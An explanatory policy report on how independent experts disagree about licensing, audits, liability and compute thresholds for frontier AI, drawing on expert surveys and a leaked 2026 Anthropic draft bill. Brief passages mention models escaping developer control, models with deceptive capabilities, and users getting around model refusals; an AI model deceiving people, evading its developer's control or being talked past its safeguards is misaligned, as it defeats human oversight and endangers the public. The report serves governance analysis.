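# How independent experts disagree about licensing, audits, liability and compute thresholds for frontier AI, and what that says about companies' objections

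## The four instruments and the argument built on expert disagreement

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day ("frontier models") and the few companies that build them. Most of it targets rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. Four regulatory instruments come up repeatedly. A government can require developers to get a licence, require them to undergo outside audits, hold them liable for the harm their models cause, or use the amount of computation that went into a model to decide whose models the rules cover. Researchers and legal scholars who take the danger seriously and have no financial stake in the outcome disagree about all four.

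AI companies' opinions about these rules are harder to interpret than those of independent experts. A company may warn that AI could be catastrophic and then object to a rule meant to prevent the catastrophe. It may be protecting its business, or it may think the rule is bad. Its stated reasons don't show which, because a company that only wanted to protect its business would also say the rule was bad.

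A case from October 2026 shows the difficulty. Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported, the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Even then the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the text with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and found it weaker in two big ways: the outside evaluators could certify themselves, and a dangerous model would be much harder to stop. (Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions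 on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.)

Hashim's explanation was that business interests had won out over safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reproduced a statement to Politico in which Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft bill's contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, had a third explanation. He thought Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. That motive is self-protective, but a person with no shares in Anthropic could also worry about officials abusing a power to halt models.

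### The benchmark argument

The benchmark argument is that a company's objection to a rule is more plausibly sincere if independent experts are also split over the rule than if they all support it. Independent experts are specialists with no job, shares, contract or other financial interest in an AI developer. A sincere objection here means one that the company would still make if the rule cost it nothing.

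Anthropic's draft relies on private evaluators to test frontier models, and labs may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. People outside the companies also treat the choice between private and government testers as open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework built around private assessors, observes that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, but leaves the decision to policymakers. So a company's preference for private testers is weak evidence of bad faith, such as wanting testers who need its money.

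The argument depends on some experts being independent, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen writers and five advisers, lists where its contributors work now. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI. A later job doesn't prove that the earlier work was biased, but anyone applying a strict test of independence would have to decide whether to count such people as independent.

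The argument also requires a substantial split among experts. In a field with hundreds of specialists, one can find a dissenter on almost anything, so a single sceptical professor is a poor benchmark. Surveys have measured the size of the split on some questions.

The most demanding condition is that the experts disagree about the same design point, meaning one specific choice within an instrument. The example is less favourable to Anthropic on this condition, because whether testers should be private or governmental is a separate design point from whether private testers need a licence. Hashim reports an objection from Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Disagreement over who does the testing does not support letting the testers certify themselves, even though both questions fall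 under the heading "experts disagree about audits".

Even when all of this holds, the argument only shifts the odds. How much it shifts them depends on how likely a purely self-interested company would have been to raise the same objection.

### When each instrument acts, and who decides

**Licensing** takes effect earliest of the four instruments. A developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model, and must wait until the regulator decides. Several current proposals would instead give the government a power to block models, so a release goes ahead unless the government steps in. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. Licensing has had some support within the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful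 models in 2023.

A **third-party audit** is an assessment of a model, or of a developer's safety practices, by an outside body. Audits mostly take place while the company is operating, since the auditor returns at intervals, though a law can also require one before release. The auditor decides the findings, and what happens next depends on the rest of the law. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to build its own case for a judge. Under a licensing law, the same finding could be enough to stop a release.

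**Liability** is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, and a court decides whether the duty applies. It may also prevent harm, if developers take more care because they expect to pay. Under the ordinary negligence standard, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement, so careful developers pay too. News reports often use "liability" for fines for breaking safety rules as well, but those fines can apply even when no one is harmed. For example, the "Great American AI Act", a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have fined developers up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

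A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one addition or multiplication). It determines which developers a rule covers but not what they must do, so a person could accept the threshold in a bill and reject everything else in it. For example, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025, both set their main compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Each added a financial test, $100 million in training cost for SB 1047 and $500 million in annual revenue for SB 53. But SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"), while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

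However, moving the threshold greatly changes how many models it covers. The EU places its heaviest duties on models at or above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two thresholds, so the EU's covered about six times as many of the models in that count.

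Some scholars would drop compute as the trigger altogether. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that rules tied to a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and proposes entity-based regulation, in which features of the company trigger the duties. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, took a step in that direction. It tied coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

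### What the disagreement is about

"Experts disagree about AI regulation" can mean at least three things, and the benchmark argument gives different results for each.

Some people disagree about whether to regulate. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer warned that a mass of costly state rules would hurt the United States in a race that was just getting underway, and that California and New York would in effect dictate policy to everyone else. Someone could share his view of state law and still want a strong federal law, but his objection is far more to regulation itself than to the wording of any clause.

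Others agree that there should be rules but differ over which instrument to use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi describes the dilemma behind this position, which is that acting too soon may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting too long leaves society exposed. SB 53 is an attempt to avoid the dilemma by making companies produce evidence first. By contrast, a coalition letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups says that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards set by government, and asks for mandatory independent audits. The signatories are mostly campaign organisations, so they aren't the disinterested experts the benchmark argument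 calls for, but their disagreement with AEI about means is real.

Then there is disagreement about design among people who want the same sort of law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He also judged it net-negative as written, because of its sweeping preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. SB 1047 divided safety-minded people in a comparable way. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported it publicly, whereas experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. (That last report is second-hand, and concerns what unnamed people would have thought, so it deserves less weight than Bengio's open support.)

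These distinctions determine which experts a company can cite. A company that says "we want regulation, just not this clause" cannot cite Thierer, whose objection would apply even without the clause. It can cite Bullock, but only on preemption, and only if it objects that the preemption is too broad.

### The law in December 2026

Very little of what the experts argue about is law yet. AEI describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, the same areas where CSIS finds the most agreement across American and European rules. At the federal level, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a voluntary pact, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three competing proposals.

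| Measure | Standing | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Requires evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for models from 10^25 FLOP, or smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose whether they used an outside auditor | CSIS |
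| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025 | Covers the same developers as SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Adds mandatory third-party evaluation to similar transparency duties | CSIS |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pact of 29 September 2026 | Companies promise to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI from hacking other systems | The Straits Times |
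| FRONTIER Act | House bill, since revised | Independent organisations evaluate models and the government can block dangerous ones, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill of 3 December 2026 | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, sets safety standards and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Hashim and colleagues |

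Of the four instruments, only compute thresholds are common in enacted law. Illinois has enacted mandatory audits. No measure in the table that is already in force requires a licence, although Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Developer liability was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the following year's state transparency bills left it out. The SAFE AI draft now includes it again, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

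The proposals have moved furthest on preemption. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. None of the three December proposals preempts stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a SAFE AI sponsor, describes that bill as a floor on which states can build. Bullock's complaint in July concerned a kind of clause that the revised FRONTIER Act no longer has, so a company that opposes the bill now cannot rely on that complaint.

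## What surveys of experts have found

The benchmark argument requires a substantial split among experts, and four surveys published between 2023 and 2026 help show where such a split exists. The surveys used different questions and sampled different people, so their numbers don't form a trend. Every sample also included some people from industry, so none of the surveys covers independent experts alone. Even so, they give a fairly clear picture of opinion on audits and compute thresholds. Nearly all the experts surveyed want outsiders to check the most powerful models, but they agree much less on who those outsiders should be and on whether training compute should decide which models get checked.

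### Near-unanimity in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists to a survey and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks).

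Respondents agreed with almost all the proposals, and only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings were negative. For instance, 98% agreed, somewhat or strongly, that labs should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them, and the average rating was 1.8. The proposal that labs avoid deploying models much more capable than any that exist drew the most disagreement, 16.2%. Support was a bit weaker for proposals involving a government. Registering large training runs with a state body averaged 1.1, and notifying one before deployment averaged 0.9.

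Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had increased agreement. The statement about model audits didn't specify who would choose the auditor, who would pay, what the auditor could inspect or what would follow from a bad result. It also didn't specify timing, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next year and another of the period just before AGI. The team kept the statements abstract on purpose, to find ideas with enough support to be worth working out in detail later.

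The statements were also about what labs should do, rather than what the law should require of them. A professor might think every lab should commission an audit but oppose a statute requiring it, perhaps because she expects the statute to lock in bad testing methods. So the 98% figure is weak evidence that experts support mandatory audits. It is stronger evidence against a company's claim that outside audits of models are a bad idea in themselves, since almost nobody in the sample took that view.

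### Effectiveness under a competent regulator

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to asking about law. They approached 303 experts and got 76 complete responses in August 2024. The respondents' fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and only 7.9% worked in industry. The respondents rated whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four types of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias.

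Respondents again rated third-party audits before deployment highly. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that these audits would be effective, and 70% to 91% said the same of reporting safety incidents. When respondents chose the ten measures that they thought would work best in combination, almost two-thirds included pre-deployment audits. Uuk and colleagues then recommended eight measures, which did not include pre-registration of large training runs, the surveyed measure most like a compute threshold.

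For all of these ratings, respondents had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This sets aside much of what scholars argue about. Someone who thinks the government lacks the staff to supervise auditors could, without contradiction, agree that well-supervised audits would reduce risk and still testify against an audit bill. Uuk and colleagues warn that a high rating doesn't necessarily mean an expert wants the measure adopted, and report that several participants thought its effectiveness depended on big "ifs". The ratings also left out most questions of cost.

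At least 91% of respondents treated each measure as feasible, but this doesn't settle the worry about execution. In the survey, "not feasible" meant only that the scientific or technical understanding wasn't mature enough. A respondent could call audits feasible in that sense and still doubt that any existing agency could oversee them.

In their written comments, experts disagreed in ways that the rating scale hid. The survey described the auditor as either a government or an independent third party, so the 62% to 87% includes both people who want government auditors and people who want private ones. Several experts commented that governments might lack the expertise and that independent specialists could do better. Others pointed to the lack of standard methods for testing many risks, or said that audits could slow innovation. Some respondents thought pre-registration would achieve little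 unless the regulator could also intervene, and one worried about abuse of a "licence to compute". Uuk and colleagues summarised these comments without counting them, so their summary doesn't show how common each view was.

### How divided experts are on compute thresholds

The most detailed evidence comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), led by the same researcher as the 2023 survey. The team invited 379 people, made up of 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part, but many skipped questions and only 116 finished.

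They rated 98 statements about thresholds on the same scale from -2 to 2. The survey defined thresholds as points above which extra precautions become necessary. A threshold can be based on training compute, on what a model can do (a capability threshold), or on the estimated probability and severity of harm (a risk threshold).

Respondents agreed most on general principles. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold averaged 1.56, the highest of all 98 statements. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set followed at 1.54.

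Ratings varied most for the statement "some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute". The average was 0.28, close to neutral, and the standard deviation (roughly how far ratings typically lie from their average) was 0.97. The standard deviation would be 0 if everyone gave the same rating, about 1.4 if ratings were spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the people strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed.

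A standard deviation of 0.97 is moderate, even though it was the largest in the survey. A hypothetical group of 100 people would produce the reported average and standard deviation if 8 strongly agreed, 37 somewhat agreed, 34 were neutral, 17 somewhat disagreed and 4 strongly disagreed. Other distributions would also fit, but none in which much more than a third of the people disagreed. A company that opposes any use of compute thresholds could therefore cite a minority of experts, possibly a sizeable one, but not half of the field.

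Judging by their answers to the other statements about compute, respondents seem to have doubted it mainly as a measure of danger, and less as a first filter. They mostly agreed (1.20) that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy. They were mildly in favour (0.68) of using it to pick out models for further scrutiny. If a model exceeded a compute threshold, they wanted the company to do additional risk assessments (0.97) and notify an independent public body (0.79).

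That difference matters for the benchmark argument because the EU and California use compute as a filter. The survey gives less support to companies that object to this use than to companies that object to treating a large training run as proof of danger.

Respondents were more unsure than divided about how many compute thresholds there should be. They leaned against having a single one (-0.53) but were almost neutral about having at least two tiers (0.24). The statement about two tiers also had the survey's highest share of "I don't know" responses (13.7%), and another 24.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. These responses are not evidence that experts oppose a tiered law or that they support one.

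The team also held a public consultation with 45 participants. Three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, four strongly opposed using them, and 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold. Anyone could take part, so this isn't a sample of experts. But as in the survey, few people were at either extreme.

### Auditors and pauses

Four statements dealt with who should verify whether a model exceeds a threshold. Accredited third parties got the highest average score, 1.28, followed by state actors at 0.89 and self-assessment by companies at 0.79. The statement that "unaccredited or accredited third-party auditors" should do it averaged only 0.46, and its standard deviation of 0.903 made it one of the five most divisive in the survey.

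That last statement is hard to interpret because someone who would accept any outside auditor would agree with it, but someone who insists on accreditation would reject it. Largely the same people strongly supported accredited auditors, so most of the drop from 1.28 to 0.46 probably comes from respondents who think accreditation is necessary, and few respondents can have opposed outside auditors altogether.

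The survey is relevant to the clause in Anthropic's draft bill that would let evaluators certify themselves, although it didn't ask about self-certification, and a self-certified evaluator might be competent. A company defending the clause could cite the survey only as evidence that experts are divided on whether every auditor needs accreditation. Critics could reply that the version with accreditation was far more popular.

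Pausing development was the second most divisive topic, with a standard deviation of 0.958. Respondents gave an average of 0.50 to using capability thresholds to decide whether development should pause. They were more favourable (0.83) when the statement specified that the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. These were the survey's closest statements to licensing, but they weren't very close, because neither gave the decision to a government. Someone could want companies to pause voluntarily and still strongly oppose a licensing agency.

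Respondents were neutral on average (0.00) about whether the unreliability of current risk estimates rules out a strict decision rule, such as a ban on deploying any model above a risk threshold. This could mean that most were neutral or that opposing answers cancelled out, but an even split between people who felt strongly is unlikely because the statement's standard deviation wasn't among the five largest.

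The other two statements in the top five were about separate thresholds for open models (0.945), whose weights anyone can download, and about giving companies the main responsibility for finding and implementing adequate safeguards (0.919).

### Why agreement falls on specific questions

Respondents agreed much less with statements about how to carry out a principle than with statements of the principle itself. The table pairs some of the statements from Schuett and colleagues' thresholds survey.

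| Principle | Average | Specific version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 | Third-party auditors, accredited or not, should verify it | 0.46 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 | Governments alone should set thresholds | -0.42 |
| There should be different thresholds using different metrics | 1.13 | Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |

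These pairs are better evidence than a comparison across surveys, because mostly the same people in the thresholds survey rated both statements in each pair. The 2023 respondents gave third-party model audits 1.8, but they were a different and smaller group, about half of them from AI labs, so the lower figures in the later survey could reflect the change in respondents.

Specific wording doesn't always reduce agreement, though. "Accredited third parties" is more specific than "unaccredited or accredited" auditors, and it drew much more agreement. Another very specific statement, that a company should notify its board of directors if a model has capabilities that are unacceptable under any safeguards, averaged 1.38. Agreement seems to fall when the detail forces people to choose between options that each have supporters, such as government or private testers, or compute or capabilities.

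Bills are full of choices like these, so a company can expect to find some expert dissent on almost any clause, even in a bill whose purpose nearly every expert supports. The existence of dissent is therefore weak evidence that the company is sincere. The size of the dissent on the particular clause would be more informative, but the surveys measured that for only a few clauses.

### Where companies and other experts differ

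The thresholds survey also compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else. These were the five largest gaps that Schuett and colleagues reported.

| Statement | Private sector | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify models that need further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 | -0.955 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | -0.417 | 0.515 | -0.932 |
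| Companies should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 | -0.833 |
| The limitations of current model evaluations make it hard to set capability thresholds | 0.667 | 1.455 | -0.788 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 | -0.78 |

On the first statement, private-sector respondents on average leaned slightly against using compute as a filter, while the others leaned towards it. This makes it harder for a company to cite experts outside the private sector against such a filter, although 0.788 is low enough that some of them may have opposed it.

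However, the groups were probably small. The paper doesn't give their sizes for this comparison, but every private-sector average in the table is a multiple of 1/12 and every average for the others is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests about 12 people from the private sector and 33 others. With 12 people, one respondent changing from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" would have moved the private-sector average on compute from -0.167 to 0.

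The confidence interval for that gap also seems to contain a misprint. It runs from -0.148 to -0.43, which excludes the gap itself. If the first number should be -1.48, the interval centres exactly on the gap of -0.955, so a misplaced decimal point is the likely explanation. The corrected interval lies well away from zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But this was the largest gap among 98 statements, and the largest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the real difference.

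The "private sector" respondents include people outside the frontier labs. Those who agreed to be named work at companies including Google and Microsoft, but also the consultancy PwC. Even a real gap between sectors wouldn't show that self-interest caused it, because the averages would look the same whether people in companies knew more about how well compute tracks danger or disliked a rule that would cost their employers money.

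The 2023 survey appears to show the opposite pattern. Across all 50 practices, lab staff were the most supportive group, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues found the lab staff's lead over both groups statistically significant, but their test made it look more certain than it was. There were 25 lab staff and 13 academics, and the test treated each of a person's dozens of ratings as a separate observation. (If each person had counted once, the test statistic for that comparison couldn't have exceeded 325. The reported value is 325,295.)

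The two surveys may be easier to reconcile than they look. Most of the 2023 statements described things labs could do voluntarily, and some labs were already doing several of them. The order of the groups changed on notifying a state body before deployment, with lab staff averaging 0.5, civil society 1.0 and academics 1.5. Private-sector respondents in the later survey also averaged 0.5 on notifying a public body, far below the other groups. By contrast, lab staff in 2023 were keener than academics or civil society on letting researchers from rival labs examine their models (1.2, compared with 0.3 and 0.2).

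People at companies may like safety practices as much as anyone but become wary when a government gets involved. This is only a guess from a few averages. None of the differences on individual statements in the 2023 survey was statistically significant, and neither survey was designed to test the idea. If it's right, a company's support for voluntary audits is weak evidence that it would accept mandatory ones.

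### Agreement about the danger

Experts who are equally worried about AI may still support different rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that experts are worried. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts respond anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

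The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further AI-specific measures. In the study, a catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

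These estimates may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Even if the estimates are poor forecasts, they are a reasonable record of what these experts believed.

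The panel also broadly agreed on who should act. On a five-point scale of responsibility, it typically gave a 4 or 5 both to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which were rated as one group. One participant argued that this group has even more responsibility than private companies because it is ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

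These results don't show which instruments the experts favoured, because the researchers didn't ask which measures work or which ones governments should adopt. In a second scenario, where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. But the researchers deliberately kept that description brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist could have lowered their estimate with licences in mind, and another with voluntary testing in mind. The paper mentions liability and mandatory insurance as ways to make developers bear more of the cost of harm, but only when interpreting the results, and the panel didn't vote on either.

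Experts' shared alarm also doesn't settle which policy to choose, because the probability of a disaster affects how much an effective remedy would be worth, but not which remedy is effective. Two scholars who both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% can disagree about licensing if one expects a licensing agency to catch dangerous models and the other expects the industry to capture the agency. So experts' alarm doesn't by itself show that a company opposing a licensing bill is ignoring expert opinion.

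### What the surveys leave out

The four surveys contain very little about licensing or liability, and neither was among the 50 practices in the 2023 survey. Liability came up at a workshop held alongside that survey, during a discussion of what was holding back good safety practice. One suggestion was that labs might hesitate to disclose risks they had found because the information could become evidence in a lawsuit.

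The 27 measures that Uuk and colleagues tested didn't include licensing or liability either. Respondents raised both only when they could suggest their own measures. Their suggestions included licensing models, vendor liability for damages, and criminal liability for harm caused by unaudited AI applications. In the public consultation on thresholds, 13 of the 45 participants supported accountability and liability requirements, and 5 wanted mandatory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification. Nobody asked the experts whether they would oppose such rules, so these figures don't show how many would.

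None of the four surveys covers all four instruments with a sample of only independent experts. Anyone applying the benchmark argument to audits or compute thresholds can at least start from survey data on how opinions vary. For licensing and liability, the evidence has to come from individual scholars' arguments, which can show that informed people disagree and why, but not how many are on each side.

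## Licensing: the case for prior approval and the case against it

Many laws let a company act and then punish it if it breaks the rules. Supporters of licensing want frontier AI developers to get permission first, because a fine can't end an epidemic or bring back a model that thousands of people have copied. Opponents doubt that a regulator could tell which models deserve permission, or could stop developers who never ask for it.

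### Why supporters want permission first

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They start from the fact that developers don't fully know what their models can do. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly with more computation and data, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved quite suddenly. (They acknowledge that researchers dispute this.) Nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do, and its abilities keep growing after release as users find better prompts, connect it to other software or train it further on their own data.

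Safeguards are unreliable too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Sometimes a model can't detect that a request is harmful, because an advertiser and a propagandist could use the same persuasive paragraph.

Finally, dangerous abilities can spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model if they have its weights, the numbers it learned in training. When Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Rivals also catch up. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had built a better model. Khawam (2026) also argues, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce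 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that developers lose control of a model's weights once they are published.

If all this is right, penalties after the event come too late, and frontier AI looks like aviation, nuclear power or drug manufacturing, where companies need permission before they do something dangerous.

However, these premises only support checking a model before release, not requiring the government's approval. A law could require the same checks and let the release go ahead unless an official objected. To justify requiring approval, one also has to believe that releasing a dangerous model by mistake is much worse than delaying a safe one, and that the checks can tell the two apart often enough to justify the wait. Much of the dispute is about the second belief.

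Anderljung and colleagues thought the licensing they proposed was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if other approaches looked inadequate. They also warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. Their paper does not represent purely independent opinion, since its 24 contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made a similar proposal at a Senate hearing in 2023. He asked for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether companies may sell new drugs, to weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI on a large scale (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for licences at the hearing.

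### How a licence would work

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), by a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, gives the most concrete description of how licensing could work. It divides the making of a model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training and deployment), each of which could need its own licence. Under this arrangement, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, would apply for a licence to run data centres fit for training frontier models. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in one of those data centres and another to release it. Congress could instead require a single licence before any work began, or license only the release but refuse permission if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

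The applicant would have to show different things at different stages. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to judge the company on how it guards against theft, whether it keeps a register of safety incidents, and whether it has assessed the risks of the planned run. Before release the regulator can examine the model itself. Smith would make developers test for dangerous abilities, fix the problems they find, demonstrate that the model behaves safely, and then keep monitoring how people use it.

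Demonstrating safety is the hard part, and Smith acknowledges that the science of evaluating AI is in its infancy. He concludes that this makes rigorous tests more necessary. A critic could instead conclude that a licence would require developers to prove their systems are safe when nobody yet knows how to do so.

Smith considers several possible regulators. The Commerce Department has run export controls on AI chips, and the Energy Department has supercomputers, national laboratories and experience keeping nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith thinks the most important quality for any of them may be speed, because the technology changes so fast.

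A developer that broke the conditions of its licence could lose it. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with banking, where European supervisors can withdraw a bank's authorisation. In the United States, revoking a licence raises legal questions that refusing one may not. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), procedural due process requires the government to clearly define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Neither work treats the Constitution as a bar to licensing.

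Revoking a license works well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it does almost nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. Approving the release of an open model is therefore close to final, which gives a cautious regulator a reason to be much stricter with open models.

### Whether a government could enforce it

Two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that malicious developers would simply train models without a licence. The government could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power. But Kapoor and Narayanan expected this to need ever more intrusive surveillance, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard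 became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models at the time, had cost less than $1 million to train. (This assumes cheap computing. Falcon used 384 chips for 60 days, which comes to about $0.8 million at the lowest cloud price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest.)

These figures support a weaker claim than "infeasible". A 44-fold fall over seven years means costs halved about every 15 months. At that rate, the cost of a training run would take more than eight years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. Costs may fall faster for language models, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would buy a few years at most. But a few years could be valuable if people used them to prepare. For example, companies that make DNA to order could start screening for dangerous sequences, which Anderljung and colleagues recommend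 alongside regulation.

The largest training runs are also the hardest to hide. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the companies supplying the computing power may be able to detect these runs even if the developer doesn't report them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident, and argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify. Neither approach helps much with a foreign developer whose government doesn't cooperate.

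Supporters and opponents of licensing rely partly on the same evidence, the rapid spread of AI. Anderljung and colleagues argue from it that models should be checked before release, while Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that such checks are likely to fail. Both can be right, because a licence could stop an American company from being the first to release a model with a dangerous ability without stopping someone abroad from reproducing that ability a year or two later.

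### Whether it would protect the leading companies

Kapoor and Narayanan's other objection is that licensing would concentrate power. If only a handful of companies could build the best models, thousands of apps would share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might face the same software at every other employer. The few licensed companies would also have more influence over public opinion and AI policy. A supporter of licensing could accept all of this and still think preventing a pandemic matters more, since these harms are mostly of a different kind.

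The two charges, that developers can easily ignore the licence and that it suppresses competition, are compatible only if they concern different people. A licence that everyone ignored wouldn't do much to suppress competition. But universities and start-ups might obey the law and give up, while criminals and hostile governments carried on.

How likely that is depends on which models need a licence. A rule with California's compute threshold would affect few small developers, because few models exceed it. But if costs keep falling, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities, and the rule would reach smaller and smaller developers. So the objection is weak against a narrow licence today, but gets stronger the longer the regulator tries to contain any particular ability.

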